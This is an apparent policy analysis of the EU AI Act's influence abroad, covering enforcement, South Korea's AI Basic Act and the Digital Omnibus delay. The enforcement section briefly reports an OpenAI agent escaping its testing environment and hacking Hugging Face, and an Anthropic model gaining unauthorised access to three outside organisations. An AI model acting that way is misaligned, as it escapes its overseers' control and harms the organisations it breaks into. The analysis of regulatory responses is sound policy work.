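| Microsoft: Windows | Versions without Microsoft's media player or browser | Competition law |
| Google: comparison shopping | Changed search listings | Competition law |
| Meta: Threads | Delayed release | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI: its services in Italy | Suspension after an order from the Italian authority | Data protection |
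| Apple: AI services | No release to EU consumers at first | The Centre names no specific law |

The AI Act is not the documented cause of any of these. The article appeared in January 2025, a month before the Act's first prohibitions took effect and seven months before its duties for general-purpose models did. A company might have held back a product in anticipation, but releasing it would not yet have broken the Act.

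The cases still show that digital products can be easy to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected this under much of the Digital Markets Act, because companies could follow different practices in different places at little cost. The Centre for European Reform added that applying an EU rule worldwide would drive customers away if the rule made the product more annoying or less useful. If the rule gives Europeans something better, however, a company may look bad for denying it to everyone else.

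By that reasoning, rules requiring tests and security measures that users never notice should spread further than rules that remove a feature. Apple's worldwide switch to the EU's common charger shows that a rule whose effects users notice can spread too, at least for hardware.

Withdrawing from Europe completely is expensive. Meta and Apple earn 22 and 24 per cent of their revenue there. A manufacturer that leaves Europe can try to sell the same goods elsewhere, but a digital service can already add users elsewhere at almost no cost, so leaving Europe does not help it replace the users it loses. The expense of leaving gives companies a reason to obey the AI Act in the EU, but not to apply it elsewhere.

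### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the Office, described the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

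During the year without penalties, many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission then asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these requests went to companies that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions.

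This supports the inference from Damro, because a large market and a binding duty were not enough to make all these companies comply, even in the EU. Some of the gaps may have been lawful, however, because Okoro and Radeljić note that models already on the market before August 2025 have a later deadline.

The AI Office also questioned developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of how people use the models. These questions had become urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they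 had volunteered insufficient.

If OpenAI made its test environments safer in response, people everywhere would benefit. But this would not be the Brussels Effect as Bradford describes it, because the company would be answering a regulator and could hardly secure a test environment for Europeans alone. The case would resemble the EU's veto of the merger between General Electric and Honeywell. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

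A spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall, the Commission's strongest sanction, would remove a model from the EU but leave it on sale elsewhere. The threat of a recall therefore has influence abroad only if developers change the model they share across markets to avoid one. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

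By late November, the reported steps were still requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the next steps, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

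For high-risk systems such as the hiring tool, the member states have to provide most of that capacity. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, a step due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

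## Since 2024: whether governments copy the AI Act and whether the EU still promotes it

In Bradford's theory, foreign governments copy EU rules after their companies adopt them, because exporters that already comply want their rivals at home bound too. Copies of the Act should therefore appear some time after companies start to comply, and businesses should be among those asking for them.

Damro's framework, applied to AI by inference, emphasises the EU's own efforts to spread its rules, such as trade and digital agreements, treaties and technical standards. Copies of the AI Act should be most common where the EU made such efforts and where the coalition in favour was stronger than the coalition against.

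A government may also use the Act simply as a template, as Bradford allows, without lobbying by exporters or pressure from the EU.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, half a year after the EU adopted the AI Act. The vote was 260 out of 264, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, described the law as following the AI Act and a Colorado law. South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026.

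The table below relies mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). It takes Korea's threshold for the largest models from *South Korea AI Basic Act*, published by the International Trade Administration, the American government's export agency.

| | EU AI Act as adopted | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Eight practices, such as social scoring | None |
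| Strictly regulated uses | "High-risk": includes hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts | "High-impact": includes hiring, loans, school assessment, health care, drinking water and nuclear safety |
| Duties for those uses | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Risk management, explanation of results, protection of users, human supervision and documentation |
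| AI-generated content | Labels | Labels and advance notice to users |
| Extra duties for the largest models | Above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Above 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $21,000) |

The EU and Korean laws are most alike in their lists of sensitive uses and in what they require of companies that offer AI for those uses. They differ most on bans and fines. The EU's highest fixed fine is about 1,700 times Korea's, and EU fines based on a company's turnover can be higher still.

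Korea's science ministry has softened the law further. Under what it calls "minimum regulation", it is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In Bach and Newman's formula, sanctioning authority is therefore close to zero for now, however similar the law's duties are to the EU AI Act's.

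The timing makes Bradford's explanation unlikely. When Korea's parliament voted, none of the AI Act's duties applied yet, so no Korean exporter was paying to comply with them and wanting its rivals to have to do the same. Some companies may have lobbied in anticipation. EU pressure would be as hard to prove here as in Damro's Korean timber example.

Voluntary borrowing fits the text of Korea's rules better, and those rules also resemble some from outside Europe. Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's and equals the one in a 2025 Californian law on advanced models.

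Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has since presented the focus on guidance before punishment in Korea's AI law as a reference for regulators elsewhere, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The article also linked differences between national rules to lower investment in AI. Bradford would expect a global company to want uniform rules, but the model here is a lighter law than the EU's.

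Korea's government is not moving towards the stricter one either. On 6 November 2026 its national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties without adding many more (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Korean lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. Ten days after the decision, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it was still unclear which companies have which duties.

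Korea's law also complicates any future test of the Brussels effect on companies. It treats hiring as a high-impact use, so the firm in Seoul that ranks job applicants must already provide human supervision for applicants in Korea. It must provide the equivalent for applicants in Lyon only from December 2027. If it then offers both groups the same safeguards, the reason may be Korean law. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that Korean industry expected little additional effect when EU enforcement began in August 2026, because Korea's own act was already in force.

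### Other governments and the European treaty

Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA) it takes part in the single market and routinely adopts its rules. Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, is not copying the Act. According to Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, it wants to stay compatible with the EU so that Swiss companies do not suffer, but it plans to adjust existing laws to the Council of Europe's AI convention.

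That convention is the clearest case of the EU trying to spread its rules. In November 2022 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate it on the EU's behalf, aiming to keep it consistent with the draft AI Act. Damro's framework covers this kind of diplomacy, while in Bradford's theory EU rules can spread without it. The result was mixed, since Switzerland is using the convention as an alternative to EU-style legislation.

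The convention's reach was also uneven. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, five of them Latin American and the others rich. None came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) noted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Korea, whose AI law has European-looking duties, therefore did not take part.

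Japan chose a much lighter law. Its AI Promotion Act applies mainly to domestic actors and does not cover activities abroad, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). Korea's act, like the EU's, covers activities abroad that affect its domestic market or users.

California and Brazil both borrowed from the GDPR when they wrote their data protection laws. But California's 2025 AI law imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", categories that have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. Brazil was still working on its AI law at the end of July 2026. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was prorogued.

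Schwab and colleagues compared the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer at the technical frontier. They looked for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding duty of evaluation on developers. (Schwab and colleagues count risk assessment, which Korea requires for the largest models, separately.)

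Governments appear to be converging if we compare the topics they address, but the EU is nearly alone in imposing enforceable duties. Similar topics are also weak evidence of EU influence, because governments worried about the same technology may well choose them independently.

### Learning from one another

Ben Crum of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam offered an explanation for this mixture in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, using Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, governments that face a common problem without knowing which rules will work each try their own approach, watch the others and copy what seems to suit their circumstances. On Crum's account, the EU is one of several regulators that copy from each other.

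One of Crum's reasons is that regulators are uncertain about the harms of AI. The EU could build its earlier digital rules on existing law, because privacy and defamation were familiar legal problems before the internet. Companies also have some interest in AI regulation, because customers may not trust their products without it.

Crum's other reason is that much of the AI Act prescribes procedures but leaves the substance open. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, but they mostly assess their own compliance, against standards that other bodies have yet to write. The Act also combines national and central supervision. Crum doubted that another country would copy the whole system. He thought other countries were more likely to copy the bans, because they are among the few concrete rules.

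Korea did the opposite, adopting much of the AI Act's procedure but none of its bans. It still borrowed selectively, as Crum's theory predicts. But in December 2024 nobody had yet applied the Act's duties, so Korea's lawmakers could learn only from the text, not from other governments' experience.

Crum's account is also hard to disprove. Governments that learn from one another may converge on rules that work, or keep different ones because their circumstances differ, so either outcome fits the account. Legislative records showing that lawmakers changed a draft because of results in another country would be better evidence.

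*The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) identified two further obstacles to copying the Act. The first is that the Act depends on European institutions, including standards organisations and product safety authorities with decades of experience. A country without them can copy the Act's duties but may have nobody to specify what those duties require or check that they are met. The second is that the Act contains compromises peculiar to EU politics.

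The EU's limited powers partly explain the AI Act's form. An expert group convened by the Commission had recommended principles adapted to each sector, but the Commission chose product safety law, under which a product must meet certain requirements before it can be sold. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and much of that power concerns the single market. Damro starts from a similar idea, that the EU is fundamentally a market, and here that influenced even a law meant to protect rights.

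Almada and Radu had reached a more worrying conclusion in 2024. As Crum summarises their argument, the product safety template compromises the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights, so a worldwide standard based on it would spread that failure and might even help undermine rights. A manufacturer can estimate how often a surgical robot will injure a patient, but unfair treatment and the gradual loss of privacy are much harder to quantify.

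A country that copies the Act may also copy a limitation it does not need, because its own parliament may be free to legislate on rights directly. This risk is smaller where other laws protect the same rights, as the GDPR does in Europe.

Damro's measure counts a faithful copy of the AI Act as successful externalization. If Almada and Radu are right, this measure is incomplete, because a country could copy the Act faithfully without making people's rights any safer. Someone starting from Manners's Normative Power Europe would judge the copy by its effect on those rights.

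### Whether EU influence on poorer countries is coercive

For poorer countries, borrowing may not be entirely voluntary. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warned that the AI Act's reach abroad could perpetuate "regulatory imperialism". Guatemalan companies would have to comply or give up the European market, and those that complied would probably lobby for the same rules at home. Bradford describes the same sequence, but the paper criticizes it. Adapting to the rules might also require substantial investment in technology and staff.

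*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reported concerns that EU-style rules poorly fit the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries. Most of those countries did not help design the frameworks that are now spreading. By contrast, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described Europe's influence as "non-coercive".

Damro counts the threat of losing market access as coercion, and by that standard the AI Act coerces companies. It does not threaten Guatemala's government, which can choose not to pass an AI law. That would change if the EU made trade preferences depend on AI legislation, as GSP+ makes them depend on human rights and labour conventions.

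The objection about unequal influence is harder to answer. Foreign groups can take part in the interest contestation over EU rules, but few small companies in Guatemala could afford lobbyists in Brussels, as American developers can. Some poorer countries are writing their own rules, however, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined.

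### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Meanwhile, the EU was postponing part of its own law. The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and several member states were late in setting up the authorities to enforce them. Industry and member states complained, according to the law firm Cooley, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

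Negotiators had hoped to agree by late April 2026 but disagreed over Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. By 13 May they had a provisional agreement, and the Council, which represents the member states, promised in a letter to approve it. The European Parliament voted on 16 June, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

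| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
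| The AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent or of children | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Other changes relaxed the law. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to help them learn about it.

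The Commission proposed exempting companies from registering systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty in a simpler form. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

Crum attributed the Commission's willingness to consider a pause in 2025 to American pressure combined with similar signals from European companies and politicians. He wrote that the Trump administration closely identified with the interests of American technology companies abroad and objected to the EU's enforcement of its digital rules. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes how the federal government also moved from a more market-driven approach towards asserting state influence under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

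The content of the Omnibus suggests that the European complaints mattered more than pressure from Washington. If that pressure had decided the outcome, the Omnibus would probably have eased the duties on general-purpose models, since most of the leading developers under EU scrutiny are American. Those duties stayed, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule. The delay to the high-risk rules helped everyone who sells or uses high-risk systems, including European banks, employers and manufacturers. But it also helped American suppliers, and the published texts cannot show what governments said in private.

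Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, is more pessimistic about the remaining rules. He thinks enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile, and that technology rules with effects abroad worked only while they attracted little political attention.

Two of Damro's three characteristics help explain the delay. Missing standards and the late designation of authorities are failures of regulatory capacity, and the complaints from industry and member states are interest contestation. The third, market size, had hardly changed. The standards were visibly late before the Commission proposed the delay, so this explanation does not depend entirely on hindsight.

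The Omnibus is consistent with Bradford's theory. Her conditions for a Brussels effect include strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and the EU will have neither for high-risk systems until December 2027. Her theory therefore predicts no Brussels effect from the rules for those systems yet, except where companies comply early. The Omnibus is also consistent with her view that foreign companies rarely succeed in weakening EU rules, if the decisive pressure for it came from inside Europe. But her conditions describe what follows when the EU has strict rules, and explain less about why it would postpone them.

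The same regulation strengthened the EU's capacity in other respects. The AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. Having one authority instead of many improves coherence. The European Union also called on the Commission, in the recitals, to give the Office enough permanent, expert staff, but this does not guarantee that they will be hired.

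The delay may still make the Act less attractive to foreign governments. Even before the Omnibus, Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation risked eroding its credibility in setting norms for others. A government that copies the high-risk duties now is adopting rules the EU has yet to apply. Until December 2027, lawmakers who want to see such duties in practice can look to South Korea, although most of the fines there are on hold.
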